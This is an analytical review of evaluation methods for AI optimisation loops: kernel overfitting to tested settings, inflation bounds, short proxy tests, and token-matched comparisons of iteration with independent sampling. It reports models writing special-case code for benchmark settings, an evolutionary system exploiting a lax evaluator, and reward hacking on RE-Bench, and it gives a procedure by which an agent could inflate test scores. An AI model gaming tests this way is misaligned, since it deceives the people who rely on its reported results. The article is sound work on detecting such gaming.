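*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) measured how often a loop that simply keeps each new version if it is better produces kernels that are good only on the tested settings. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 wrote kernels for an Apple M1 Pro's graphics processor. Ten of the 22 tasks come from scientific computing and twelve from cryptography.

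Each task has a working starting kernel, three tested settings and one held-out setting. The settings differ in, for example, input size, number system or data distribution. In each of 10 to 15 rounds, the model received the best kernel so far and its speed on each tested setting, then wrote a new kernel. The selection score was the geometric mean, across the three tested settings, of the fraction of the hardware limit that the kernel reached, or zero if any output was wrong. Gallego ran only the final kernel on the held-out setting. He explained the score in the prompts but never asked the models to game it.

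A run counts as a win if the final kernel is at least 1.05 times as fast as the starting kernel on the tested settings. The win transfers if the kernel also gives correct results on the held-out setting and is at least 1.05 times as fast there. Of 65 completed runs, 53 were wins, and 16 of those (30%) did not transfer. On the held-out setting, ten of the 16 kernels were slower than the starting kernel, four were about as fast, and two gave wrong results.

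Timing noise probably explains little of this. When Gallego timed four starting kernels eight times each, the scores of three varied by only 0.1% to 0.6%. The fourth kernel finishes in under a millisecond, and its score varied by about 10%.

### How the wins failed

Gallego sorts the failures into four kinds and a benign group. The table gives one example of each, with speedups over the starting kernel.

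| What went wrong | Number of wins | Example | Tested settings | Held-out setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the code for the tested settings is fast | 9 | Sumcheck, Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.14 | 0.90 |
| The code for untested settings is wrong | 2 | Table lookup proof, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.5 | wrong output |
| The task text named the held-out setting, and the kernel has special code for it | 4 (counted as transfers) | Keccak hash, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.4 | 15.7 |
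| The method suits only the tested kind of data | 3 | Sorting curve points into buckets, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.87 | 1.02 |
| Benign: the held-out setting left no room for improvement | 2 | Number-theoretic transform, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.40 | 1.01 |

Sumcheck is a step in some cryptographic proofs that multiplies d tables of numbers together. d was 2 in all the tested settings. In the fourth round, Claude Opus 4.7 added finely tuned code that runs only if d is 2, which it called "the benchmark case". The held-out setting had d = 3 and a different number system, so the kernel ran its general code, which was slower than the starting kernel. Unlike the submissions that Nvidia rejected from SOL-ExecBench, this kernel does all the work it should. Human programmers also write fast paths for common inputs, and the result would suit someone who only needs d = 2, but it is a failure here because the task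 required a general kernel.

A solution can fit the test without special code for any setting. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 worked on a kernel for carry-less multiplication, which is binary multiplication without carrying and is used in encryption. It rewrote a shared routine so that each thread looks up partial products in a small table. With the tested settings, each thread uses the routine three times, and the kernel ran 2.10 times as fast as the starting one. The held-out setting has numbers twice as long, and each thread uses the routine 15 times. The tables then no longer fit in the chip's registers, and the kernel ran at 0.34 times the starting speed, though its results were still correct. The model's reasoning over ten rounds contains no mention of the longer numbers.

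Gallego counts this as an implicit form of fingerprinting, but overfitting seems a better name because the kernel doesn't detect which setting it is running on. The win didn't recur in a second run, where all ten of the model's candidates were slower than the starting kernel. In a second run of the sumcheck task, by contrast, the model wrote a different kernel that was again slower on the held-out setting (0.89).

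The wrong code in the lookup task looks like an ordinary bug. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote code for two number systems, but the loop tested only one. A constant in the untested code was off by 5 in about 9 billion. GPT-5.5 got the constant right, and its kernel was 46 times as fast on the tested settings and 27 times as fast on the held-out one.

In the bucket task, the test data spread the points evenly over the buckets, while the held-out data put about 38% of them in a single bucket. Gemini's kernel assigns each bucket to one thread, so one thread did much of the work while the others waited. This kind of failure is hard to find by reading the code because no branch in the kernel refers to the test.

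In the two benign cases, the improvement was real but could not appear in the held-out results. For the number-theoretic transform, memory bandwidth limits the starting and final kernels equally at the held-out size. For the wave simulation, both kernels already reached 97% of the hardware limit.

### How much does the 30% figure mean?

The other 37 wins passed their held-out tests, so those tests were not impossibly hard. One kernel by Claude Opus 4.7 adds up points on an elliptic curve. It reads the curve's parameters from memory and handles every curve the same way, and its speedup was 2.70 on the tested curve and 2.71 on a new one. GPT-5.5's sumcheck kernel still had a speedup of 4.28, down from 10.1, on the same held-out setting where the speedups of the other two models' kernels fell below 1.

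But the 37 include the four kernels with special code for a setting named in the task text. Counting those four as failures and excluding the two benign cases gives 18 of 53, or 34%. The pass mark is also low. Claude Opus 4.7's bucket kernel counts as a transfer even though its speedup fell from 8.36 to 1.18.

With so few wins, the 95% confidence interval around 30% runs from about 20% to 44%, even if the wins are treated as independent. The rate also depends on how different the held-out settings are from the tested ones, so it doesn't measure how often kernels overfit in general. The sorting of failures into kinds is even less certain. A language model, Claude Fable 5, graded the failures, and Gallego reviewed the grades. A second AI grader agreed on 15 of 21 cases.

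Gallego attributes the fingerprinting to selection pressure alone. The experiment shows that models fingerprint without being asked to game the test, but it has no control condition without selection. The models had the scoring formula and the tested settings from the start, so they might have written the same fast paths in a single attempt. GPT-5.5 justified one of its branches with "since the benchmark sizes are already known".

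### When the agent knows the held-out setting

Gallego had mistakenly named the held-out setting in the text of three tasks, so had each model do those tasks twice more, once with the original text and once with the mention of that setting removed. The table shows speedups on the held-out setting. An asterisk marks kernels that contain code written specially for it.

| Task | Model | Setting named | Setting removed |
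|---|---|---|---|
| Keccak hash | Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.03 | 15.95 |
| Keccak hash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.30* | 11.01 |
| Keccak hash | GPT-5.5 | 10.49* | 10.53 |
| Kyber transform | Claude Opus 4.7 | wrong output | 2.29 |
| Kyber transform | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54 | 2.17 |
| Kyber transform | GPT-5.5 | 2.31* | 0.68 |
| Hash chain | Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.43 | 16.82 |
| Hash chain | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.33* | 20.32 |
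| Hash chain | GPT-5.5 | 20.90 | 20.79* |

Naming the setting in the text led to special code in four of nine runs, and all four cases disappeared when the text no longer named it. Seven kernels passed with the setting named and eight without, so naming it didn't make the test easier to pass overall.

The leak may have hidden a failure in only one case, GPT-5.5's kernel for Kyber, an encryption standard. Gallego concludes that the kernel passed only because of its special code, which is plausible because Kyber's held-out setting needs different arithmetic. But the other two models did better on Kyber without the leaked information, and results varied a lot between runs. In the original experiment, which also named the setting, their Kyber kernels had held-out speedups of 2.21 and 3.96. In the repeat with the same text, one gave wrong results and the other ran at about half the starting speed.

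Removing the held-out setting from the text doesn't help if an agent can guess it. The hash-chain task held out 32-byte hashes, but that width is standard in a published signature scheme, and GPT-5.5 wrote special code for it without seeing it in the text. GPT-5.5 also tuned the kernel for the other widths, so the kernel is good. Still, passing on a standard width is weak evidence of how the kernel would do on an unusual one.

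### A bound on the inflation

Gallego also gives a mathematical limit on how far feedback can inflate a score. Suppose the test set contains N settings, drawn at random from everything the solution is meant to handle. All scores lie in a range of width B, and the agent receives k bits of feedback in total. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − β, no candidate's measured score exceeds its true average by more than

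r = B × √( ((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N) )

The proof works like the Ladder's, because k bits of feedback can lead the agent to at most 2^(k+1) different candidates.

If a model learns only whether the loop kept its candidate each round, ten rounds give k = 10. With three settings and 95% confidence, r is 1.33B, which is larger than the whole range of scores, so the bound guarantees nothing. Lowering r to a tenth of the range would take about 530 settings, or about 67,000 with the detailed timings that the models actually received.

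A second result shows that inflation can really grow at this rate, but it needs a further assumption. A program must be able to recognise which of m equally common groups a test setting belongs to, and to raise or lower its score by σ on each group. If m is an even number no larger than N/4, an agent can make m/2 comparisons and build a program that is no better on average but whose expected measured score is too high by at least

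(σ/8) × √(m/N)

Suppose large and small inputs are equally common in use, but a test set of eight has five large ones and three small ones. A program that gains 10 points on large inputs and loses 10 on small ones scores 10 × (5 − 3)/8 = 2.5 points higher on the test, but no higher in use. Comparing its score with the original program's once is enough to show which group is more common in the test. These gains add up over many pairs of groups. For 48 settings in 12 groups and a σ of half the score range, six comparisons inflate the score by at least 3 points out of 100. In Gallego's simulation, six comparisons inflated it by 14 points.

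The theorem proves that an agent could game the test by following a deliberate procedure. It doesn't show that a model trying to write fast code will do so, though Gallego presents it as a proof that gaming is inevitable. The theorem also doesn't cover the kernel tasks, because each has three fixed settings instead of a large random sample. This makes fingerprinting easier, but it also means the formula can't predict the 30%.

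A third result limits the inflation when test settings are hard to guess. If no single setting has a probability above μ, and a program has special code for at most L settings, the expected inflation is at most 2σL√(μ/N). An agent can easily list the few standard moduli for the Kyber transform. But if the held-out setting is instead an input size with about 100,000 possible values, special code for 128 of them adds at most 0.018σ to the expected inflation on 2,048 tests. This limit applies only to code that names exact values. It doesn't cover a branch for all sizes below some threshold, or a method that suits only evenly spread data.

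### Short tests that stand in for long ones

In other loops, the tested cases are the right ones but the test is too short. In *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search*, Shrestha, Timofte and Ignatov (2026) studied programs that alter training images, for instance by cropping them, to make an image classifier more accurate. Language models wrote some of the programs, and a brute-force search tried 6,000 combinations of standard operations per dataset. To select among the candidates, they scored each one by the classifier's accuracy after one epoch (one pass through the training data). They then retrained the classifier for 20 epochs with each of the ten best candidates from each search method.

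| Dataset and classifier | Rank correlation between 1-epoch and 20-epoch accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ResNet | 0.76 | 0.58 to 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 0.47 | 0.20 to 0.68 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 0.02 | −0.28 to 0.33 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | −0.02 | −0.32 to 0.28 |

The short test can mislead because altering images slows learning at first but helps later. On CIFAR-10, a standard method that makes one random alteration to each image reached 46.7% accuracy after one epoch, compared with 58.3% without alterations. A loop that selected on that result would have rejected the method, but after 20 epochs it reached 80.4%, compared with 76.6% without alterations.

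With ResNet on CIFAR-10, brute force had the highest average score of five search methods after one epoch of training and the lowest after 20. The ranking of the five methods partly reversed, with a rank correlation of −0.60 between the two orderings. Random orderings of five methods would give a correlation at least this negative about one time in six, so the result for individual candidates is stronger evidence.

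That result is also uncertain, because most of the retrained candidates had high one-epoch scores, and correlations tend to shrink within a narrow range. Shrestha and colleagues checked for this and found that the one-epoch scores of two classifiers still had a correlation of 0.82 within the same range. But most of the retrained candidates scored near the top of that range, so the check doesn't settle the question. One epoch may be enough to weed out bad programs even if it isn't enough to rank the good ones, as a loop needs to do late in a search.

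Training a model on the short test can worsen its long-run results. Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on pairs of programs ordered by one-epoch accuracy. On CIFAR-100, its best one-epoch result rose from 16.5% to 24.6%, while its best 20-epoch result fell from 58.3% to 49.1%. On SVHN, where the short test predicts long-run results well, both results rose. Each accuracy comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

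A somewhat longer test might be enough. Accuracy after 10 epochs correlated with accuracy after 20 at 0.84 to 0.92, but these figures are optimistic because they compare two points in the same training run. Autoresearch's five-minute training runs carry a similar risk, so it matters that Karpathy's changes also helped a larger model.

### A search whose held-out scores kept rising

Selection doesn't always lead to overfitting. In *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution*, Borthwick (2026) used RoboPhD, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites an agent program. One task was finding scientific papers, with 66 examples used to search for better programs and 267 held out. The other was data-science coding, with 100 examples used in the search and 900 held out. Borthwick took programs from several points in four finished runs and scored them on the held-out examples.

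| Run | Start | Round 2 | Leader at round 6 | Leader at round 11 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper search, high budget | 0.048 | 0.255 | 0.421 | 0.424 | 0.470 |
| Paper search, low budget | 0.048 | 0.353 | 0.395 | 0.406 | 0.414 |
| Coding, high budget | 0.691 | 0.721 | 0.823 | same as final | 0.863 |
| Coding, low budget | 0.694 | 0.763 | 0.824 | 0.832 | 0.844 |

The score rose at all 15 steps. Some steps, such as the one from 0.421 to 0.424, are small enough to be noise, since differences between other agents on these 267 queries had a standard error of about 0.011. The overall rise in each run is far too large to be noise.

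This rules out a search that improves on its own examples while getting worse on new ones. The selection scores could still be inflated, but we can't check because the table doesn't include them. Hu and Tang's loops on TREC also made large held-out gains, but their selection scores were far too high.

The choice of held-out tests is probably the main reason these results look so different from the kernel results. Borthwick's held-out examples come from the same benchmarks as the examples used in the search, while Gallego deliberately chose settings of a different kind. Borthwick doesn't claim that the programs would work on other tasks.

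Special cases also help less in RoboPhD, which draws 14 or 20 examples at random each round. A trick for one example helps only in the rounds that include it, about three to five per run. Gallego's loop, by contrast, used the same three settings every round.

The instructions also differed. Borthwick told the model that the goal was a high score on unseen problems and that the visible examples were "a training signal, not the target". In one run, the model wrote that it was deliberately not adding a special case for a particular problem. But Borthwick didn't run the search without this text, so we don't know how much it helped. One could separate these explanations by running Gallego's tasks with new random settings each round, with and without such an instruction.

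### Choosing held-out tests

The held-out tests should cover the uses the solution is meant for. If a kernel will only ever run on three matrix sizes, special code for those sizes is an advantage, and testing it on a fourth would penalise good work. If the kernel has to be general, the held-out tests should use settings the agent can't easily list. Gallego's lattice simulations had held-out grids with sides of 192 and 1,536, which exposed GPT-5.5's special code because it covered only powers of two. Changing the distribution of the data or the amount of work around a routine can reveal failures that a new size would miss.

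A single held-out setting is a weak test, because the agent's kernel may do unusually well or badly there for reasons unrelated to generality. Evaluators should also check that the starting kernel leaves room for improvement on each held-out setting, so that they don't count a lack of improvement as a failure where none was possible.

Testing only for correct output isn't enough when the goal is speed. Eight of the nine kernels in the largest group of failures gave correct results on the held-out setting but ran slower than the starting kernel. Searching the code for branches on particular values can quickly find some of these failures, but it would have missed the carry-less multiplication kernel and the wrong constant.

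Gallego argues that rules in the prompt don't help. The sumcheck task prohibited hardcoding settings, so the winning kernel read d from memory, as required, and then checked whether it was 2. However, no prompt prohibited special cases or asked for speed on other settings, so a clearer rule might still work.

Before relying on a short test, evaluators should run a sample of candidates at full length and compare the two rankings. The sample should include candidates with mediocre scores on the short test, because a sample of only the top scorers can't reveal good candidates that the short test wrongly rejects.

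## Does iterating do better than many independent attempts?

A model can make gains that hold up on held-out tests without learning anything from earlier rounds. If it makes 50 attempts at a problem, it will usually find something better than its first solution, because the loop keeps the best one. This could explain much of o3's improvement over ten iterations on the engineering benchmark EngDesign.

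To show that iterating helps, an evaluator needs a control in which the same model, with the same budget, makes independent attempts from the task description alone and submits the best one. The evaluator then needs to score both submissions on tests that neither search used, since the best of many independent attempts also benefits from luck.

### What an equal budget buys

A round in the loop usually uses more tokens than an independent attempt, so giving the loop 50 rounds and the control 50 attempts doesn't make their budgets equal. In each round, the agent first rereads the task, the current solution and some record of earlier rounds. Suppose an independent attempt takes 10,000 tokens: 4,000 for the task description and 6,000 for the model's reasoning and code. In the loop, each round also leaves 1,200 tokens of notes that every later round rereads. The first round then takes 10,000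 tokens and the fiftieth 68,800, for an average of about 40,000. Because the history keeps growing, 100 rounds would take about 3.5 times as many tokens as 50.

At 40,000 tokens a round, 50 rounds cost 2 million tokens, which would pay for 200 independent attempts. If each try has a 2% chance of solving the problem and the rounds teach the agent nothing, the chances of at least one success are

50 rounds: 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

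200 independent attempts: 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

To draw level, the loop needs a chance per round, p, for which (1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.98²⁰⁰. This gives p = 1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8%, so the feedback has to make each try almost four times as likely to succeed. If the first ten rounds teach nothing, the other 40 need about 9%. In general, if a round costs c times as much as an independent attempt with a success chance of q, the loop breaks even at

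p = 1 − (1 − q)^c

Iterating is most likely to do better than independent attempts when a single attempt almost never works. If one attempt in 100,000 succeeds, 200 independent attempts have only a 0.2% chance of producing a solution. An agent that can reach a solution by debugging over many rounds will easily beat that.

### Evolutionary search at equal tokens

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, applied this control to three evolutionary search systems in which a language model edits programs from an archive. The systems were OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve; EvoX, which also revises its own selection rule; and AdaEvolve, which adapts its search as it runs.

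All three systems used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini on five tasks. Two are mathematical: packing circles into a square, and placing points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible (the Heilbronn problem). The others are scheduling transactions, planning a data broadcast at low cost (Cloudcast) and scheduling the work of a language-model server (PRISM). Each system made 40 runs of 200 rounds on each task, for 600 runs in total. For the control, GPT-5 mini wrote 8,000 programs per task from the task description alone.

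The logs record the tokens used by every model call, including retries, so Oved and colleagues could plot each run's best score against the tokens it had used. One candidate took between 15,600 and 38,600 tokens, depending on the system and task, compared with 4,100 to 6,000 for an independent attempt. On average, one candidate used as many tokens as 5.7 independent attempts. On the same task, one system used up to 1.9 times as many tokens per candidate as another, so even two evolutionary searches with the same number of rounds can differ widely in total tokens.

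The table shows the best score from evolutionary search divided by the best score from independent attempts, so 1.00 is a tie. Each range covers the three systems.

| Task | Equal number of candidates | Equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn | 1.31 to 1.33 | 1.23 to 1.28 |
| Cloudcast | 1.02 to 1.06 | 0.99 to 1.05 |
| Circle packing | 1.02 to 1.04 | 1.01 to 1.04 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.03 to 1.04 | 1.02 to 1.04 |
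| PRISM | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At equal tokens, evolutionary search led by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 pairs of system and task, and the other three pairs are all on Heilbronn. The table gives only modest support for Oved and colleagues' conclusion that the advantage of such systems is often an accounting artefact. Matching tokens instead of numbers of candidates cut the average lead from 9% to 7%, and 11 of the 15 pairs were already within 5% at equal numbers of candidates. Independent sampling gained little from the extra attempts because it had nearly stopped improving. The last doubling of attempts raised the best score by less than 0.5% on three tasks, by 1.4% on Heilbronn and by 3.6% on Cloudcast.

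Checking the winning programs made a much bigger difference. On transaction scheduling, AdaEvolve's best program scored 5.06 times as high as the best independent attempt, but it had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, which the evaluator accepted. When Oved and colleagues re-ran the candidates and credited only complete schedules, the ratio fell to 1.02. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used this exploit.

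The remaining leads are small, but most are not due to chance, since the 95% interval includes a tie for only one of the 15 pairs. Whether a small lead matters depends on the task. A 4% improvement may matter little for a scheduler that someone will soon rewrite, but a lot for a mathematical record.

Other models benefited more from evolutionary search. With Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, its lead over independent sampling at equal tokens was 1% to 7% on circle packing and 17% to 26% on Heilbronn, much as before. But with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lead was 6% to 15% on PRISM, 15% to 25% on transaction scheduling and 53% to 59% on Cloudcast, where GPT-5 mini had gained almost nothing. Across all three models, the lead was 5% or less in 13 of 30 comparisons, so independent sampling often came close, but it came out ahead only once.

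A larger budget might have helped evolutionary search further. The comparison stops at 28 to 48 million tokens, where the independent attempts ran out. By then the evolutionary runs had used only about a fifth of their logged tokens, and their scores were still rising.

### Which models gain from the rounds?

Iterating helps only if seeing earlier solutions improves the model's next try, and models differ in how well they use those solutions. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models through the same evolutionary loop on eight tasks, including planning short routes, improving prompts, fitting equations to data and writing rules for packing bins. Each run had 30 rounds, usually with ten candidates per round. Every model ran twice per task from the same starting solutions, for a total of about 72,000 model calls. Zhang and colleagues measured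 first-attempt skill as the best of 12 attempts without feedback.

Averaged over all tasks, first-attempt scores predict final scores well, with a correlation of about 0.88 across the 15 models. They are much worse at predicting how one model will do on one task, where they explain only about 10% of the variation. The correlation was 0.71 on one route-planning task and close to zero on one equation task. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model ranked seventh on first attempts, with 42.8 points out of 100, but first after the loop, with 81.6. GPT-4o had the best first attempts, at 53.3, and finished with 77.4.

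The models that did best made frequent small improvements. The share of rounds with a new best solution explains about 20% of the variation in final scores, or 25% together with first-attempt skill. Part of this relationship is automatic, because a final score is the sum of the improvements that led to it.

A more informative measure is how often a model's candidates beat the parent solutions it was given. This predicted the final score even after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for first-attempt skill and the size of the edits. Models that made larger edits tended to do worse, apparently because these edits beat the parents less often. Producing unusual candidates made a new best solution more likely only while the candidates in a round stayed fairly similar to each other.

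Zhang and colleagues also had a second model write some of the candidates. Its first attempts were about as good as the original model's, but it had a poorer record of improving on parent solutions. The more candidates it wrote, the worse the final results were on a 60-city routing problem and on bin packing. The effect was weaker and less consistent when the solutions were prompts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that swapping models changes more than the ability to refine a solution, so the experiment doesn't isolate that ability.

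These results help with choosing a model for a loop, but they don't show that the loop beats independent attempts, because the first-attempt scores come from 12 tries and the final scores from up to 300. The models are also old, with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro among the strongest, and newer models may use feedback differently.

### Programming contests

The gains from iteration look much larger on ALE-Bench (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from 40 past contests on the Japanese programming site AtCoder. The problems have no known exact solution. In one, a program has to choose 50 of 1,000 delivery orders and plan the shortest route that serves them. Some contests last about four hours and others one to two weeks.

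An agent can test its program on 50 public cases as often as time allows. The final result comes from a separate evaluation on the contest's own cases, so luck on the public cases shouldn't inflate it. Where the program would have ranked among the human entrants determines its performance score, on a scale similar to Elo where the human average is 1260.

| Model | One attempt | Four hours of refinement | Cost per problem, one attempt | Cost per problem, refinement |
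|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 841 | 1520 | $0.04 | $7.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 832 | 1352 | $0.47 | $11.13 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 769 | 1217 | $0.01 | $2.14 |

Refinement added 448 to 679 points but cost far more than a single attempt. For o4-mini-high, four hours of refinement cost about 175 times as much as one attempt, and the model wrote more than 100 programs per problem. Comparing one program with the best of 100 can't show whether the gain came from learning between rounds or just from making more attempts.

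The newer results nearly provide the missing control. In the March 2026 version of Sakana AI's *ALE-Bench Leaderboard* (2025), the score for one attempt comes from the median of 15 samples. A conference poster by Imajuku and colleagues plots refinement with up to 16 times the single-attempt budget. If the leaderboard also gave the best of those 15 samples, readers could compare it with 16 rounds of refinement. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ALE-Bench* page covers 102 models at five refinement budgets, but records only whether the evaluator accepted each program. Acceptance doesn't show which programs are better, since o4-mini-high and the much newer GPT-5.3 Codex both score 98%.

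Imajuku and colleagues also built their own agent, ALE-Agent, and tested it with Gemini 2.5 Pro on ten of the problems. A basic version scored 1167, slightly below plain refinement at 1198. Adding advice on standard techniques to the prompt raised the score to 1264 at about the same cost as plain refinement, $11 per problem. The full version, which develops many alternatives at once, scored 1879. However, it wrote about 1,000 programs and cost $100 per problem, so much of the gain may come from the larger budget.

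Making many attempts helps most in short contests. According to Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*, a person revises a program perhaps a dozen times in four hours, while ALE-Agent produces hundreds or thousands of candidates. The agent came 21st among more than 1,000 people in a live four-hour contest in May 2025. Sakana AI reports that a later version, using $1,300 of computing, won a contest against 804 people.

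On the ten benchmark problems, ALE-Agent scored 2285 in the short contests but only 1474 in the long ones, where people have time to rethink their approach. *The FM Agent* (2025) describes an evolutionary system that scored about 100 points higher overall than ALE-Agent. Its lead came entirely from the long contests, where it scored 1702. A better search may help where extra attempts do not, although a difference in budget could also explain the lead.

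Comparisons with people also depend on how the benchmark combines results across contests. o4-mini-high is in the top 12% of people by AtCoder's rating, which rewards a few excellent contests and hardly penalises bad ones, but in the top 22% by average performance. Imajuku and colleagues recommend using the average for AI systems, because the rating exaggerates the ability of a model with uneven results.

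### Kernels that fresh attempts rarely solve

*Evolving Agent Teams* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) looks at kernels for which separate attempts tend to get stuck in the same place. When progress stalls, a supervising agent studies why and replaces the current team with one that has different roles. All teams share files containing earlier teams' code, results and notes.

The main example is an attention kernel for the language model DeepSeek-V3 on Nvidia's H100 chip. The chip has fast matrix instructions that are hard to use correctly. A single Claude Code agent abandoned them after repeated errors, tuned a simpler design and reached 0.51 times the speed of FlashInfer's expert-written kernel. With the same model and at the same cost, the evolving team reached 0.74 times. With a larger budget it reached 1.21 times, and its kernel was faster than FlashInfer's on 36 of 47 workloads.

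The search first had to accept a slower kernel. The first team's kernel ran at 0.15 times FlashInfer's speed. The first correct kernel to use the fast instructions ran at 0.065 times, so a rule that kept only improvements would have discarded it. Later, three teams in a row failed to use the fast instructions for the second half of the calculation. An earlier team had recommended a method that would work, but only in its own report, which the later teams ignored. The supervisor then had an agent combine all the findings in one document, and that team got the method to work in a separate test.

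Restarting the other systems might not have helped. Cao and colleagues ran two specialised kernel-writing systems twice each, with $800 per run. K-Search settled on the slower matrix instructions both times and reached 0.60, while CUDAForge used no matrix instructions in either run and reached 0.45 and 0.28. The evolving team used the fast instructions in both runs and reached 0.72 and 0.69.

Cao and colleagues ran each main setting only twice and reported the better result. If the evolving team and K-Search were equally good, both team runs would still beat both K-Search runs one time in six. The gap between the two methods is large compared with the difference between repeat runs, so chance would produce it less often than that. However, two runs are too few to estimate how much the results vary.

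The comparison with a fixed team of four roles is weaker still. It comes from a single run, and the fixed team used Claude Opus 4.7 while the evolving team used Opus 4.6. Cao and colleagues also give the fixed team's result as 0.55 in their introduction but 0.31 in their experiments section.

These comparisons favour one way of iterating over others, but none includes many independent attempts. The $800 spent on one run could have paid for eight $100 attempts by Claude Code, and we don't know whether the best of them would have beaten one long run.

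### Tokens, time, evaluations and money

Independent sampling comes closest to matching iteration on tasks where one model call can write a complete, nearly optimal program, as GPT-5 mini did for circle packing and PRISM. The best evidence for iteration at equal budgets comes from Heilbronn, Gemini's results on Cloudcast, and AGENTGA's data-science contests, where inheriting earlier work beat repeated fresh starts by about four points. Iteration probably also does better on hard kernels and two-week contests, because a working solution there takes long debugging or several redesigns, but the results so far lack the control needed to confirm this.

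The ranking can also change with the resource the evaluator holds equal. Suppose the loop in the opening example does learn something, and each of its 50 rounds has a 5% chance of success, which gives it a 92% chance overall. The table shows how independent attempts, still at 2% each, compare under four kinds of budget.

| What both methods get equally | Independent attempts | Their chance of success | Better method |
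|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 200 | 98% | Independent attempts |
| Evaluations | 50 | 64% | Loop |
| Money | about 55 | 67% | Loop |
| Wall time, with ten attempts at once | 500 | over 99.9% | Independent attempts |

The number of evaluations matters most when each one takes a long time, as in autoresearch, where every candidate needs five minutes of training. Independent attempts take less wall time because they can run in parallel, while each round has to wait for the one before. The table assumes that an attempt takes as long as a round and that ten times the hardware is available.

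Comparing iteration with independent attempts by cost gives a different result from comparing them by tokens, because some tokens cost more than others. At the prices that Cao and colleagues use for Claude Opus 4.6, a million tokens cost $25 when the model writes them, $5 when it reads them for the first time, and $0.50 when it rereads them from a cache. In the example, an average round rereads 34,000 tokens and writes 6,000, which costs about 17 cents. An independent attempt rereads 4,000 and writes 6,000, which costs about 15 cents. The round uses four times as many tokens but costs only slightly more.

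This saving depends on the history staying the same from one round to the next, but evolutionary systems often change the parent and examples in each prompt. Oved and colleagues report token counts because prices change, and suggest that readers multiply by the current rate. Readers need separate counts for written, new and reread tokens to do that properly.

The results of real comparisons also depend on how the budget is set. CompoundingKernel's controller beat a coded search tree when both had equal time, but not when both had the same number of attempts. On METR's research-engineering benchmark RE-Bench, whether people or agents do better depends on the hours allowed. Cao and colleagues had a team of agents and a single agent speed up the same language-model server on a Mac. After each had spent $200, the team's version was 1.056 times as fast as the starting one and the single agent's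 was 1.047 times as fast, practically a tie. When both stopped after 20 hours, the team's version was 1.083 times as fast, but the team had spent $509 and the single agent $200.

The result also depended on the test workload. At $200 each, the single agent was ahead of the team on the workload that both had used for selection (1.060 to 1.050), but the team was ahead on both held-out workloads.

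## What do these evaluations show about AI doing AI research?

AI companies use loops like these to estimate how much of their own research could be taken over by agents. Making training code faster is a real part of that research, and a program can measure the result. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a test in which every new Claude model speeds up the same training code. According to Prime Intellect, OpenAI reported a run on a GPT-2 training contest in its documentation for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of this work is also useful in itself. Changes from Karpathy's autoresearch set a nanochat record, and kernels written by agents have reached the top of public leaderboards.

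It is harder to tell what a rising score on one task implies about research as a whole.

### RE-Bench

In 2024, METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, released RE-Bench, an early benchmark for AI research by agents. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes it as seven research-engineering problems in machine learning, designed to compare agents with human experts under time limits. The scoring scale runs from the starting solution to a reference solution. Whether agents or experts score higher depends on the time limit, so a lead for agents at one limit doesn't mean that they match experts in general. In 2025, METR reported reward hacking by agents on the benchmark.

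RE-Bench has since become part of a broader measure, METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* lists the RE-Bench paper as one of three that document the measure. The tasks are now becoming too easy. Anthropic reports that METR put Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, close to the most METR can measure without new tasks.

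### Reproducing human records

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small GPT-2 model to a fixed validation loss as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Between June 2024 and May 2025, participants cut the time from 45 minutes to under 3 minutes. The training code for each record is public, so an agent can start from the same code as the person who set the next record.

Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned these records into 19 tasks. In each task, an agent gets the code of one record and tries to match the next. Its score is the *fraction of speedup recovered*:

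fraction recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

If the old record is 12 minutes, the new one is 10 and the agent reaches 11.2, the fraction is (12 − 11.2) / (12 − 10) = 0.4. An agent that makes no progress gets 0, and one that beats the new record gets more than 1.

The fraction becomes unreliable when two records are close together. With records of 3.00 and 2.95 minutes, a timing error of 0.02 minutes changes it by 0.4. The benchmark's overall score is a plain average, so a gain of a few seconds counts as much as one that halved the training time.

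In some runs, the agents also received hints about the next record, as pseudocode, a description in words, a short paper, or a combination. Zhao and colleagues tested four models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with five search methods and 20 attempts per search. With six hint conditions and three repeats, they did 6,840 runs of about ten hours each.

Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the human speedup on average. Hints helped, but the agents still struggled to reproduce improvements that the hints described in detail. These models therefore had trouble both finding the ideas and implementing them. For o3-mini with text hints, later records tended to be harder to match.

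Independent attempts generally did at least as well as iterative search. All five methods had the same number of attempts, which usually favours iteration. But 20 attempts give little opportunity to learn from feedback, and the models tested are old.

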